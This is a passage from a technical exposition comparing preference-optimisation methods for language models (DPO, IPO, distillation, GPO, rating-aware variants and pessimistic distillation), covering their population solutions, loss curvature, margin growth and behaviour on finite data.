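With the same rewards, A would beat B 83% of the time, B would beat C 67% of the time, and A would always beat C. The mean label would be (r(y) − r(y'))/3, which is a difference of scores, so the projection would leave no error.

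Under this preference model, IPO with τ = 1/6 would produce the same policy as regression on the true rewards with β = 1, for any μ with full support. Independence would no longer matter either, because each pair's mean label would be right whatever the rest of the dataset contained. The 1 or 0 in Fisch and colleagues' identity would then behave like a reward with noise added.

The same construction works for any reward with a bounded range, with the slope chosen to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. In principle, a developer could use a reward model to generate random labels this way and train with IPO instead of distillation, but there would be little reason to, since the reward model already supplies the exact differences and the labels would only add noise. The construction shows that, given suitable labels, IPO can reach every solution that reward regression can reach for bounded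 rewards. Human preferences would rarely fit this construction, since a preference probability can't keep rising linearly with the reward difference past 100%.

### When pairs are not independent draws

Without independence, the projection still exists, but its scores are no longer win rates. Fisch and colleagues give a simple example in their Proposition 7, though they present it as a weakness of IPO's loss rather than a result about sampling.

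Suppose a reference policy gives three responses, A, B and C, equal probability, and a dataset contains two comparisons, A over B and B over C. IPO can fit both exactly, with each margin equal to the target 1/(2τ), so A's margin over C is twice the target.

Now add the comparison that these two imply, A over C. Measure margins in units of the target, and let γ be the margin between neighbours. The loss is

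2(γ − 1)² + (2γ − 1)²,

which is lowest at γ = 2/3. The total spread shrinks from 2 to 4/3. With τ = 0.5, the probability of A falls from 67% to 56%, even though the only new evidence is in A's favour.

The spread between the first and last responses shrinks more in longer chains. For n responses in order, the neighbouring comparisons alone give a spread of n − 1 target margins, and adding all the implied comparisons reduces it to 2(n − 1)/n. With ten responses, the spread drops from 9 target margins to 1.8.

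Fisch and colleagues argue that seeing A beat C should make us more confident that A is better than C, whereas IPO moves the two closer together. They compare IPO with pessimistic DPO, which adds a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π) to DPO's loss. In their numerical tests on three responses, adding the implied comparison between A and C made no visible difference to pessimistic DPO's solution. They attribute this to the shape of pessimistic DPO's loss, which doesn't rise quadratically on both sides of the target.

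The objection is fair if we read a label as evidence about the size of a quality gap. But the larger dataset matches IPO's derivation. It contains every pair once, as independent draws from a uniform μ would on average. Such draws would also sometimes pair a response with itself, but Hu and colleagues note that those pairs only add a constant to the loss. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The margin between A and C should then be (2/3)/τ, which is exactly 4/3 of the target.

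The chain, by contrast, can't come from independent draws, because they would sometimes pair A with C. Its wider spread departs from IPO's objective, and adding the missing comparison between A and C corrects this. The same reasoning explains the limit on longer chains, since IPO's optimal margins can't exceed 1/τ, which is twice the target margin.

The next table compares these datasets with one in which every pair includes the best response. All labels agree with the order A, B, C, and margins are again in units of 1/(2τ).

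| Comparisons in the dataset | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, and B with C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three pairs, equally often | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| A with B, and A with C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row, the mean labels are all 1, so no set of rewards can match all of them. When the dataset includes all three comparisons, the regression spreads the error across them. When one is missing, the whole error falls on that comparison because nothing in the dataset constrains it.

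Reward regression with fixed rewards would give the same policy from all three datasets, because its target for A against C is the sum of its targets for the other two pairs.

The last row of the table resembles a common way of building datasets. Sun and colleagues, for example, sample several responses to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and score them with a large reward model. They take the highest-scoring response as the winner and a random other one as the loser. If a prompt has responses A, B and C, and A scores highest, B is never paired with C. IPO's population solution then leaves B and C tied, relative to the reference policy, as in the earlier example of pairs from two different models. Distilling the scores on the same pairs would recover B's advantage over C, because B's gap to A is smaller than C's.

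## How much of the difference lies in the loss function, and how much in the target?

When the targets are fixed numerical rewards, changing the loss function doesn't change the population solution. When the targets are labels it usually does, because different loss functions can turn the same preference probability into different margins. Crossing the two choices separates their effects:

| | Target is a label | Target is a difference in rewards |
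|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | DPO | Reward-aware preference optimisation, in its KL form |
| Squared loss | IPO | Distillation, and REBEL's first round |

With full coverage and an unrestricted policy, all the methods in the right-hand column give the best policy for the rewards, because each loss is lowest when every margin matches its target. DPO and IPO generally give different policies, as they did for the three responses in the previous section.

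### One margin, many loss functions

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat learning from labels as a classification problem. A classifier sees two responses and outputs a number whose sign predicts the winner. Counting wrong predictions gives a loss with no useful gradient, so statisticians replace the count with a function f that decreases, at least at first, as the output moves towards the right answer. Generalized preference optimization (GPO) uses βh as the output and minimises

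E[f(βh(y_w,y_l))].

DPO uses the logistic loss for f and IPO uses the squared loss. The hinge loss gives a version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), an earlier preference method. Tang and colleagues also list three classification losses that no existing preference method used. In the table, z stands for βh, and p is the probability that people prefer the first response. The third column gives the z that minimises the expected loss on a single pair, and the fourth gives the coefficient of the IPO loss that each loss resembles when margins are small.

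| Loss | f(z) | Best z | Equivalent τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | log(p/(1 − p)) | β/4 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 2p − 1 | β/2, exactly |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 if p > 1/2, −1 if p < 1/2 | None |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | β/2 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | 2p − 1 | β/2 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | log(p/(1 − p)) | β/4 |

Some of these losses share a population solution. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the Savage loss gives the same policy as DPO, and the exponential loss at β gives the same policy as DPO at 2β. Training could still go differently, because the Savage loss isn't convex and its gradient almost vanishes on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. That makes it robust to mislabelled pairs, but it can also leave real mistakes uncorrected.

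The hinge loss discards the strength of a preference, since the margin that minimizes it is the same whether people prefer the first response 51% or 99% of the time. SLiC also fits GPO only loosely. In the form Agarwal and colleagues list, its margin has no reference policy, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to the supervised one.

Tang and colleagues extend the equivalence theorem for DPO to every loss function f. A policy that minimises the GPO loss is the best policy for a reward that minimises E[f(r(y_w) − r(y_l))]. When f is the squared loss and the responses are drawn independently from μ, the result is IPO's policy.

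### Why DPO resembles IPO when margins are small

Near z = 0, we can approximate any smooth f by a quadratic. The logistic loss has value log 2 at zero, slope −1/2 and second derivative 1/4, so

log(1 + e^(−βh)) ≈ log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8 = (β²/8)(h − 2/β)² + log 2 − 1/2.

The constants don't affect the minimum, and without them the expression is IPO's loss with a target margin of 2/β. IPO sets its target at 1/(2τ), so the targets match when τ = β/4. The quadratic approximation is more accurate than a second-order expansion usually is, because the logistic loss has no cubic term at zero. At βh = 1, the error is 0.005.

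It gets worse as preferences become stronger. The next table shows the value of βh that each method reaches for two equally common responses.

| How often people prefer the first response | DPO | IPO with τ = β/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.96 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.00 |

The last row matters most in practice, because a pair with a single label looks like a 100% preference. Training begins at h = 0, where the two methods make almost the same updates. With β = 0.1, they still push a labelled pair apart with similar force at h = 10. At h = 20 the quadratic loss stops pushing, while DPO's force is about a quarter of its initial value. At h = 40 the quadratic loss pushes the margin down as hard as it pushed it up at the start, while DPO still pushes it up slightly.

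The expansion fails in another way for the hinge loss. The hinge is linear around zero, so the expansion has no quadratic term and does not capture the kink at z = 1, which eventually stops the margin from growing.

The quadratic term, β²h²/8, penalises movement away from the reference policy and resembles the KL penalty in RLHF. Tang and colleagues show that the KL divergence has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as the average of h² over pairs drawn from the current policy. The offline losses instead average h² over pairs drawn from μ.

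That substitution can lead gradient descent to the wrong solution. Tang and colleagues construct an example in which μ and the reference are each a mixture of three bell curves, and the policy is the reference shifted by one trainable number. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the penalty computed on μ also has local minima at shifts far from zero, where training could stop without returning to the reference. Close to the reference, the two penalties tend to rise and fall together, so the problem arises mainly when the policy is far from it.

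### GPO's function is not ΨPO's

*Generalized Preference Optimization* and the IPO paper each define a family of methods by a single function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* merges the two families by presenting GPO's formula under the name ΨPO, with Ψ as a convex function of the margin. In the IPO paper, which introduced ΨPO, Ψ is a function of a preference probability.

The distinction between Ψ and f matters for IPO, where Ψ is the identity but f is (z − 1)². If f were also the identity, training would minimise the margin itself and push the winner's probability relative to the loser's towards zero. Reversing the sign would increase the margin without limit.

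Advice about Ψ doesn't carry over to f either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend a bounded Ψ because it limits how far near-certain preferences can move the policy. A bounded f doesn't impose that limit. The Savage loss, for example, always lies between 0 and 1, but on a pair with one recorded winner it keeps falling as the margin grows, as DPO's loss does.

Ψ and f also differ in that Ψ defines a goal without specifying how to reach it from labels, whereas f defines a loss that a developer can compute on each labelled pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) another special case of its formula, but KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so its data contain no winner and loser to compare.

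### Each loss has a matching preference model

Agarwal and colleagues analyse **proper** losses, which they define as losses for which the best prediction for a pair depends only on the preference probability p. That prediction is 2p − 1 for the squared loss and the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), for the logistic loss.

Margins add up across pairs, so a policy can reach these values on every pair only if the values add up in the same way. For the logistic loss, the log-odds must be differences of scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model. For the squared loss, 2p − 1 must be a difference of scores, which gives a linear preference model like the one in the previous section.

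The squared loss can fit Bradley-Terry preferences exactly only if the responses to each prompt have at most two distinct rewards. Let p be the probability that one response is preferred to another. An exact fit requires the values of 2p − 1 for A over B and for B over C to sum to the value for A over C. Under Bradley-Terry, 2p − 1 equals tanh(gap/2), where gap is the difference in rewards, and tanh(a) + tanh(b) is greater than tanh(a + b) for all positive a and b.

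DPO likewise has trouble fitting linear preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 62.5% and A to C 87.5%. The values of 2p − 1 are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. The first two add up to the third, so IPO can fit all three pairs. The log-odds are 1.10, 0.51 and 1.95. The first two add up to 1.61 rather than 1.95, so DPO can't fit all three pairs, even though the preferences contain no cycle.

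Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how much this failure costs DPO. Let f*(y,y') be the log-odds that people prefer y to y'. For three responses drawn independently from μ, they define the **triangle-curl** as the average of

(f*(y_1,y_2) + f*(y_2,y_3) + f*(y_3,y_1))².

The lowest loss that DPO can reach may be higher than that of a predictor that can give every pair its own value. The difference is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the scores are unrestricted, it is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. It is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, provided the true preference probabilities and those the policy implies all lie between δ and 1 − δ. A larger network can't remove this difference, because the preferences cause it.

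We can check the theorem on the earlier cycle of 80% preferences. Under uniform sampling, the triangle-curl is 3.84, so the theorem bounds DPO's unavoidable extra loss between 0.026 and 0.160. Direct calculation gives 0.128.

The upper bound has a second term for policies that can't represent the best-fitting scores, which is the mismatch Gopalan and colleagues studied. The two problems can occur together, but only the mismatch shrinks as the model grows.

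Wills and colleagues also relate the extra loss to the policy's accuracy, which they define as how often training raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the other one. This accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most the square root of twice the extra loss. In the cycle example, the bound is 51 percentage points and the true shortfall is 20. As with IPO's target margin, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model ranks pairs correctly.

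The same construction works for IPO if we replace the log-odds with 2p − 1. For a squared loss, the extra loss is exactly one third of the triangle-curl, so we don't need upper and lower bounds. Wills and colleagues' results for DPO exclude completely certain preferences because their log-odds are infinite. DPO and IPO also differ most on these preferences.

### A bound that favours the squared loss

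Agarwal and colleagues bound how far a trained policy can be from a benchmark, π*, which is the policy whose margins minimise the expected loss on every pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, π* is the best policy for the true reward. If a policy's population loss is within ε of the benchmark's, then

E[KL(π* ‖ π)] ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + e^R Cε/(2c),

where the average is over prompts. The divergence runs from the benchmark to the trained policy, so it is large when the trained policy neglects responses that the benchmark often produces. The bound depends on these assumptions:

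- **Realisability.** The policy class contains π*. This means that one policy can reach the best margin on every pair at once.
- **Curvature.** The loss rises at least quadratically, at a rate set by c, as margins move away from the benchmark's.
- **Coverage.** A policy whose scores are accurate on the sampled responses is also accurate on those that π* produces. The mean squared error can grow by a factor of at most C.
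- **Boundedness.** Every response has a log-probability between −R/4 and 0 under every policy considered. The base policy's log-values are equally bounded, so margins stay between −R and R.

The proof first uses curvature to show that a small excess loss implies small errors in the margins. It then uses coverage to extend this to the benchmark's responses, and boundedness to convert the errors into a KL divergence. The lemmas in the proof actually give √(2Cε/c) for the first term, so poor coverage weakens every part of the bound.

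The squared loss does better because its curvature is the same everywhere. For (z − 1)², c is 2, the value in Agarwal and colleagues' table of results. Their text gives a more cautious 1/2. The logistic loss flattens as margins grow. With z = βh, its curvature is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.10 at z = 2 and 0.018 at z = 4. At the end of their DPO run, the average margin was about 73 with β = 0.1, so z was about 7.3, where the curvature is 0.0007. When the curvature is this small, a policy can have almost the lowest possible loss while its margins are far from the benchmark's.

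Each bound measures the distance to that loss's own benchmark, so a smaller bound for IPO doesn't put it closer to DPO's target policy. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and a prompt has responses with three distinct rewards, the squared loss has no such benchmark, and the theorem doesn't apply to IPO. Agarwal and colleagues relax realisability to an approximate form in the conference version. They also concede that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

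The bound is also too loose to give a useful numerical prediction. A 50-token summary whose tokens have a typical probability of 37% has a log-probability of about −50. R must then be at least 200, which makes e^R at least about 10^87. The theorem describes a mechanism by which a flat loss can let margins drift, but experiments are needed to show how much that matters.

### Between a label and a reward

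A preference label identifies the winning response, and ratings also give the margin. Several methods use both, or use ratings in a loss designed for labels. In the table, d is the winner's rating minus the loser's. The third column gives βh at the population solution in a simple case with two equally common responses, Bradley-Terry preferences with a true reward gap of 1, and accurate ratings. The offset δ is 1 and β₁ equals β.

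| Method | Loss on one pair | βh | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | 1 | |
| DPO with a constant offset | −log σ(βh − δ) | 1.65 | DPO at δ = 0 |
| RDPO | −log σ(βh − (β/β₁)d) | 2 | DPO as β₁ → ∞ |
| RIPO | (βh − (β/β₁)d − ½)² | 1.23 | IPO with τ = β as β₁ → ∞, and distillation with coefficient β₁ as β → ∞ |
| ML-RDPO | −log σ(βh) + (d − βh)²/(2V) | 1 | DPO as V → ∞, and distillation as V → 0 |
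| Reward-aware, KL distance | −q log σ(βh) − (1 − q) log σ(−βh), with q = σ(d) | 1 | DPO at q = 1 |
| Reward-aware, squared distance | (βh − d)² | 1 | Distillation, or IPO with τ = β if ½ replaces d |

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset in 2024. It requires the winner to lead by an extra amount, which can be constant or depend on the responses' scores. A constant offset applies to whichever response wins, so it doesn't simply add to the margin. When people are evenly divided, the offsets for the two responses cancel and the margin stays at zero. When 73% prefer one response, an offset of 1 raises βh from 1 to 1.65. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, also has a constant offset, but it changes the margin as well as the target, because it drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the response's length.

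An offset equal to a difference in scores, s(y_w) − s(y_l), is really a change of reference policy. Let h_s be the log-ratio margin measured from a new reference proportional to π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β). Then

βh(y,y') − [s(y) − s(y')] = βh_s(y,y').

The new reference is the policy that distilling the scores would produce, so DPO with this offset is equivalent to distilling the scores first and then running DPO with the distilled policy as the reference. Agarwal and colleagues make the same reduction, but they multiply π_ref by the score when it should be multiplied by the exponential of the score.

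Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive this kind of loss from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They add a multiple of the rating, βr̂(y)/β₁, to the unknown reward and repeat DPO's derivation, which gives rating DPO (RDPO). Replacing the logistic loss with a squared one gives rating IPO (RIPO). Both use a new reference policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β₁), so a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight.

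This construction counts the same information twice when ratings and labels agree. If the ratings equal the true rewards, RDPO's solution is the best policy for those rewards with a KL coefficient of ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is smaller than β. In their main experiments with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Viano and colleagues set both β and β₁ to 0.1, which would give a coefficient of 0.05. An improvement over DPO with β = 0.1 could then come partly from the weaker KL penalty.

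Their third method, **ML-RDPO**, avoids the double counting by treating the label and the rating gap as two independent measurements of the same reward gap. It assumes the rating gap has normally distributed errors with variance V. Maximum likelihood then gives DPO's loss plus 1/(2V) times distillation's loss. If both measurements are right on average, the solution is the same for every V. Because the loss is a sum, a developer can leave out the rating term for pairs that have no ratings, which RDPO's loss doesn't allow.

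MAPPO, another method that Viano and colleagues compare with theirs, multiplies β by the rating gap for the rejected response only, so its loss is no longer a function of h. Because the two responses have different coefficients, the prompt term in the implicit reward doesn't cancel, and the equivalence theorem for DPO doesn't apply to MAPPO.

### What the ratings guarantee

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can reduce the data needed. Their theorems assume Bradley-Terry labels, responses drawn independently from one data policy, rewards of at most M, and a policy class that contains the best policy for every bounded reward. Let N be the number of pairs, and let C_max describe how well the data cover the worst-covered policy in the class. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor for the size of the class, the shortfall from the best KL-regularised score is at most

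- √(C_max M² e^(4M)/N) for DPO,
- √(C_max min{M² e^(4M)/N, E}) for RDPO, where E is the mean squared error of the rating gaps,
- √(C_max min{M² e^M, M² + V}/N) for ML-RDPO.

The exponentials arise because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward gaps. With a gap of 5, the weaker response wins about one comparison in 150, and with a gap of 6, about one in 400. Using labels to distinguish these gaps takes enough comparisons to see how often those rare wins occur, whereas a rating gives the size of the gap directly.

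RDPO's guarantee is hard to use because it requires β₁ to equal β times the ratio of E to DPO's error term, and nobody can calculate E without knowing the true rewards. The choice of β₁ also changes the problem that the guarantee refers to, since the shortfall is measured with the KL coefficient ββ₁/(β + β₁). As the ratings become perfect, β₁ and this coefficient both go to zero, so the theorem then concerns a policy that maximises reward with no KL penalty. Distilling the same ratings would instead give the best policy for whatever β the developer wanted.

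Viano and colleagues note that their proof for ML-RDPO also gives distillation a bound proportional to √((M² + V)/N). ML-RDPO's bound is therefore the better of distillation's and one for DPO. Going by these bounds, the preference labels improve on distillation only if V exceeds M²(e^M − 1). With M = 3, the rating errors would need a standard deviation above about 13, on a reward scale only 3 wide. These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so labels may help in practice when rating errors are much smaller, but the theory gives little reason to expect it when the ratings are unbiased.

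Neither theorem covers RIPO. ML-RDPO's assumptions also exclude ratings with a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, and more data wouldn't correct that bias.

### Keeping DPO's loss but changing its target

In Sun and colleagues' framework, reward-aware preference optimisation, the distance can also be a KL divergence. Viano and colleagues trace this form to the 2024 technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4. This form converts the rating gap into a preference probability q, then fits the policy's implied probability σ(βh) to q.

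The KL form is DPO with the randomness removed from the labels. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards r̂ and each gives a label of 1 or 0, DPO's expected loss over those labels is exactly the KL form's loss. With q first in the KL divergence, setting q = 1 gives DPO's loss on one label. Viano and colleagues put the policy's probability first, which makes the divergence infinite at q = 1, so their version can't include DPO.

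Sun and colleagues also list REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline among the methods their framework covers. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. With two responses, each one's baseline is the other's reward. If the reward includes the KL penalty, the update is proportional to

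([r(y) − βu(y)] − [r(y') − βu(y')]) ∇h(y,y'), with u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first factor is r(y) − r(y') − βh(y,y'), so the REINFORCE update is also a gradient step on the squared distance, up to a constant factor. The two methods therefore make the same update when both responses are newly sampled from the current policy. On stored pairs, the squared loss still has the right solution, but the REINFORCE update no longer estimates the gradient of expected reward.

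Once the target is a numerical reward, the choice of distance matters only if the policy can't fit every pair. Near the solution, the KL distance is approximately ½q(1 − q)(βh − d)². This is distillation's loss with a weight that depends on the rating gap, and a pair with no gap counts about 38 times as much as a pair with a gap of 5. In Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example, with all three pairs equally common, the KL form gives θ = −0.21. DPO gives the same value because the two have the same expected loss when the rewards are exact. Squared distance gives −0.25 and RLHF gives −0.33, so switching from KL to squared distance closes about a third of the gap between the KL form and RLHF.

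## What happens to the equivalences with finite data and missing responses?

On a finite dataset with one label per pair, DPO usually has no best policy, because its loss keeps falling as the margins grow. IPO and distillation avoid this problem because their targets are finite. But none of the three losses determines how much probability goes to responses that the dataset leaves out. The policy that RLHF would choose with the same teacher still minimises the distillation loss, but so do infinitely many others.

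### DPO when each response appears in one pair

Fisch and colleagues analyse a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, with a policy that has a separate parameter for every response. The policy can then set each pair's margin h independently. DPO's loss on a pair, −log σ(βh), approaches zero only as h goes to infinity, so every global minimiser has an infinite margin on every pair, for any β (their Proposition 1). Such a minimiser is a limit that policies with positive probabilities can approach but never reach.

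Corollary 1 describes these limits. If π_ref gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy minimises the loss exactly when it gives no probability to any rejected response and some probability, however small, to every preferred one. The remaining probability can go to any other responses, including ones that appear nowhere in the data.

Suppose a prompt has five responses, a to e, that are equally likely under π_ref. In the dataset, a beats b and c beats d, while e never appears. One policy gives a and c almost 50% each. Another gives them 0.1% each and e 99.8%. Both policies make a 10,000 times as likely as b, and c 10,000 times as likely as d, so their DPO losses are identical, at 0.0001 per pair with β = 1.

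In RLHF, β weighs a KL penalty against a finite reward, but in DPO's loss it only multiplies the margin. Reducing the loss on a pair to 0.01 takes a margin of 4.6 with β = 1 and 46 with β = 0.1, and in both cases a larger margin would reduce the loss further. Fisch and colleagues write that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change where training ends.

The equivalence theorem for DPO and RLHF doesn't apply here, because no finite reward minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on these data. If a reward model's scores were unlimited, training would also push a's score infinitely far above b's, and the RLHF policy's probability of b would go to zero for any finite β. RLHF avoids this in practice only because its reward model's scores stay finite.

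DPO's margins can diverge even when pairs share responses. If a group of responses wins every comparison against responses outside the group, raising the whole group's scores by the same amount always lowers the loss. Such groups are common when each pair has only one label.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, remark that the degeneracy applies only to unconstrained policies with a separate parameter for each response. Their own analysis limits the size of the parameters, which keeps the margins finite. Without that limit, the margins can diverge even when responses share parameters, as another of Fisch and colleagues' examples shows below.

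### Finite targets still leave unseen responses free

IPO with τ = 0.25 has a target margin of 2 on each labelled pair. Distillation has the same target if β = 0.5 and the teacher scores a and c at 1 and b and d at 0. Each preferred response should then be about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. Every policy in this table meets the target exactly on each labelled pair, so its loss is zero under both objectives.

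| Policy | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on e | 44% | 6% | 44% | 6% | 0% |
| Nearly everything on e | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Mostly on the first pair | 79% | 11% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 5% |
| RLHF, if the teacher scores e at 0.5 | 38% | 5% | 38% | 5% | 14% |

RLHF reaches a single policy because the teacher also scores e, and the policy can generate e during training. Distillation on these two pairs never uses that score.

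More comparisons fix more probability ratios, but only among the responses they link. If b also beat c, the three comparisons would link a, b, c and d, and the loss would fix all the ratios among them, but not how the total probability is split between those four and e. In general, if the comparisons divide the responses into k linked groups, counting each unseen response as its own group, the loss leaves k − 1 numbers undetermined. For a language model, nearly every possible text is its own group, so no real dataset meets the full-support condition of the distillation theorem.

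With distillation, a developer can at least reduce the number of missing responses by generating more, including bad ones, for the teacher to score.

### Shared parameters decide where the probability goes

Training may not find a bad policy even if the loss permits it. Suppose each of the five responses has its own logit and training starts from π_ref. Gradient descent on the IPO or distillation loss raises the logits of a and c by 1, lowers those of b and d by 1, and leaves e's unchanged, which gives the policy in the table's last row. DPO would keep raising the logits of a and c until those two responses had nearly all the probability. None of the three losses would move probability to e.

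A network's parameters affect many responses at once, which changes the outcome. Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently from one set of word probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C, D and E, the preferred text is "A B C D" and the rejected one is "A B C E". The two differ in only one word, so training raises the logit of D and lowers that of E. If all words start equally likely, the preferred text starts with a probability of 0.16%. This rises to 0.22%, then falls as D takes probability from A, B and C, which the text also needs.

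At a margin of 5, which is IPO's target with τ = 0.1, the preferred text has a probability of 0.02%, and "D D D D", which nobody judged, has 41%. IPO stops there with zero loss. DPO with β = 0.1 has only reduced its loss from 0.69 to 0.47, so it continues to widen the margin. Fisch and colleagues prove that under DPO an upper bound on the preferred text's probability never rises during training, and that the model comes to favour texts that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the pair. The decline is faster when the two texts are similar, so stopping early enough for similar pairs can leave dissimilar ones underfitted.

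Moving probability to unseen responses can also be right. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three initially equally likely responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The policy's logits are linear in these features. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, β = 1, and the dataset compares only the first two responses. DPO fits their margin of 1, which also puts the third response's logit 1 above the second's. The probabilities change from 33% each to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the dataset become less likely, but the result is exactly the RLHF policy because the reward is also linear in the features. If the third response's true reward were −5, the dataset would be the same, so DPO would produce the same policy even though it favors the worst response.

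### How fast the margins grow

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculate how the margin on one pair changes during training. They treat gradient descent as continuous in time, t, which is proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For DPO,

dh/dt = βσ(−βh).

Once βh is large, the right side is about βe^(−βh), so e^(βh) grows at a nearly constant rate of β². The margin therefore grows like log(β²t)/β. With β = 0.1, each doubling of the training time eventually adds about 7 to the margin.

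IPO's squared loss pulls the margin towards its target with a force proportional to the remaining distance, so

h(t) = 1/(2τ) + (h(0) − 1/(2τ)) e^(−2τ²t).

The gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate of 2τ² for the loss that Xu and colleagues use in their proof, (τh − ½)². For the usual form, (h − 1/(2τ))², the rate would be 2 for every τ. The next table uses their formulas, starting from h = 0.

| Training time | DPO margin, β = 0.1 | IPO margin, τ = 0.1 |
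|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 5.0 |

If a fraction ε < 1/2 of the labels are flipped, DPO's margin converges to log((1 − ε)/ε)/β and IPO's to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), at the same rate as before. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO's limit falls from infinity to 22, while IPO's falls from 5 to 4. The losses reach these same margins when people prefer one response 90% of the time.

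The noise result assumes that correct and flipped labels average out for each pair, which can't happen if every pair has a single label. A sufficiently flexible model can then fit the flipped labels too, with infinite margins in the wrong direction, so noise wouldn't keep DPO's margins finite in the disjoint dataset above.

The analysis has a more basic restriction. It includes only two responses, whose probabilities always sum to one, so probability can't move to unseen text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe when the model breaks down. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l). A small step on the pair moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, which changes log π(y_w) in proportion to

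‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

When the gradients are strongly aligned, the preferred response becomes less likely even though the margin rises, as in the bag-of-words example.

Xu and colleagues' experiments support the contrast between bounded and unbounded margins. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1. After 2,000 steps, DPO's margin had reached 1,540, while IPO's fluctuated around 5. In six other models, DPO's margins reached 204 to 629 and IPO's stayed near 5. But IPO didn't always settle at its target, with margins of 8.5 on one set of school mathematics problems and 1.1 on a programming dataset.

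The evidence for the logarithmic formula is weaker. At a margin of 1,540, βh is 154, and under the formula the gradient that increases the margin would have vanished long before that point. The margin probably kept growing because Adam rescales small gradients and because pairs that share parameters also change one another's margins. Xu and colleagues concede that with Adam the theory predicts only whether margins stay bounded, not how fast they grow.

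Flipping 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels reduced DPO's final margin from 1,041 to 114, 97 and 64. The formula predicts 29, 22 and 14. Xu and colleagues get close to the measured values by dividing β by 4.4, a factor they fitted to the run without noise. Changing the time scale can't change the margin's limit, so this factor must reflect interactions between pairs, which the two-response model omits.

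### Pessimistic distillation and pessimistic DPO

Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to train against a set S of plausible rewards instead of a single one. The policy maximises its worst-case improvement over the reference:

min over r in S of {E_π[r] − E_ref[r]} − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes any constant difference between reward models. If S contains only the true reward, the objective reduces to ordinary RLHF. If S is very large, almost any change from π_ref scores badly under some reward in S, so the policy stays close to π_ref.

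Theorem 2 gives the solution. Take the best policy π_r for each reward r in S, and choose the one with the smallest forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy can respond to each reward separately. Writing r as the implicit reward of π_r turns the improvement over the reference into

β KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

The KL penalty cancels the first term, and the worst case minimises the second.

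The swap requires S to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Fisch and colleagues also state the theorem for a finite list of reward models, where it can fail. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, β = 0.5, and two reward models, each giving 1 to a different response and 0 to the other. The policy given by the theorem chooses one response 88% of the time and has a worst-case score of −0.54, which is lower than the reference policy's score of 0.

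For training, they replace the exact constraint with a penalty:

distillation loss + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π).

With several teachers, the loss uses the one the policy currently fits best. With a single teacher, the penalty is equivalent to pessimism over the set of rewards whose differences are close enough to the teacher's in mean squared error. That set is convex, so the objection above doesn't apply.

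The forward KL divergence averages over responses from π_ref, so it becomes very large if the policy almost never produces a response that π_ref often produces. In the five-response example, it resolves the ambiguity because the loss on the pairs depends only on the ratios within each pair, while the forward KL is smallest when each linked group keeps its total reference probability. As γ approaches zero, the policy's probabilities approach 35% each for a and c, 5% each for b and d, and 20% for e, which is e's reference probability.

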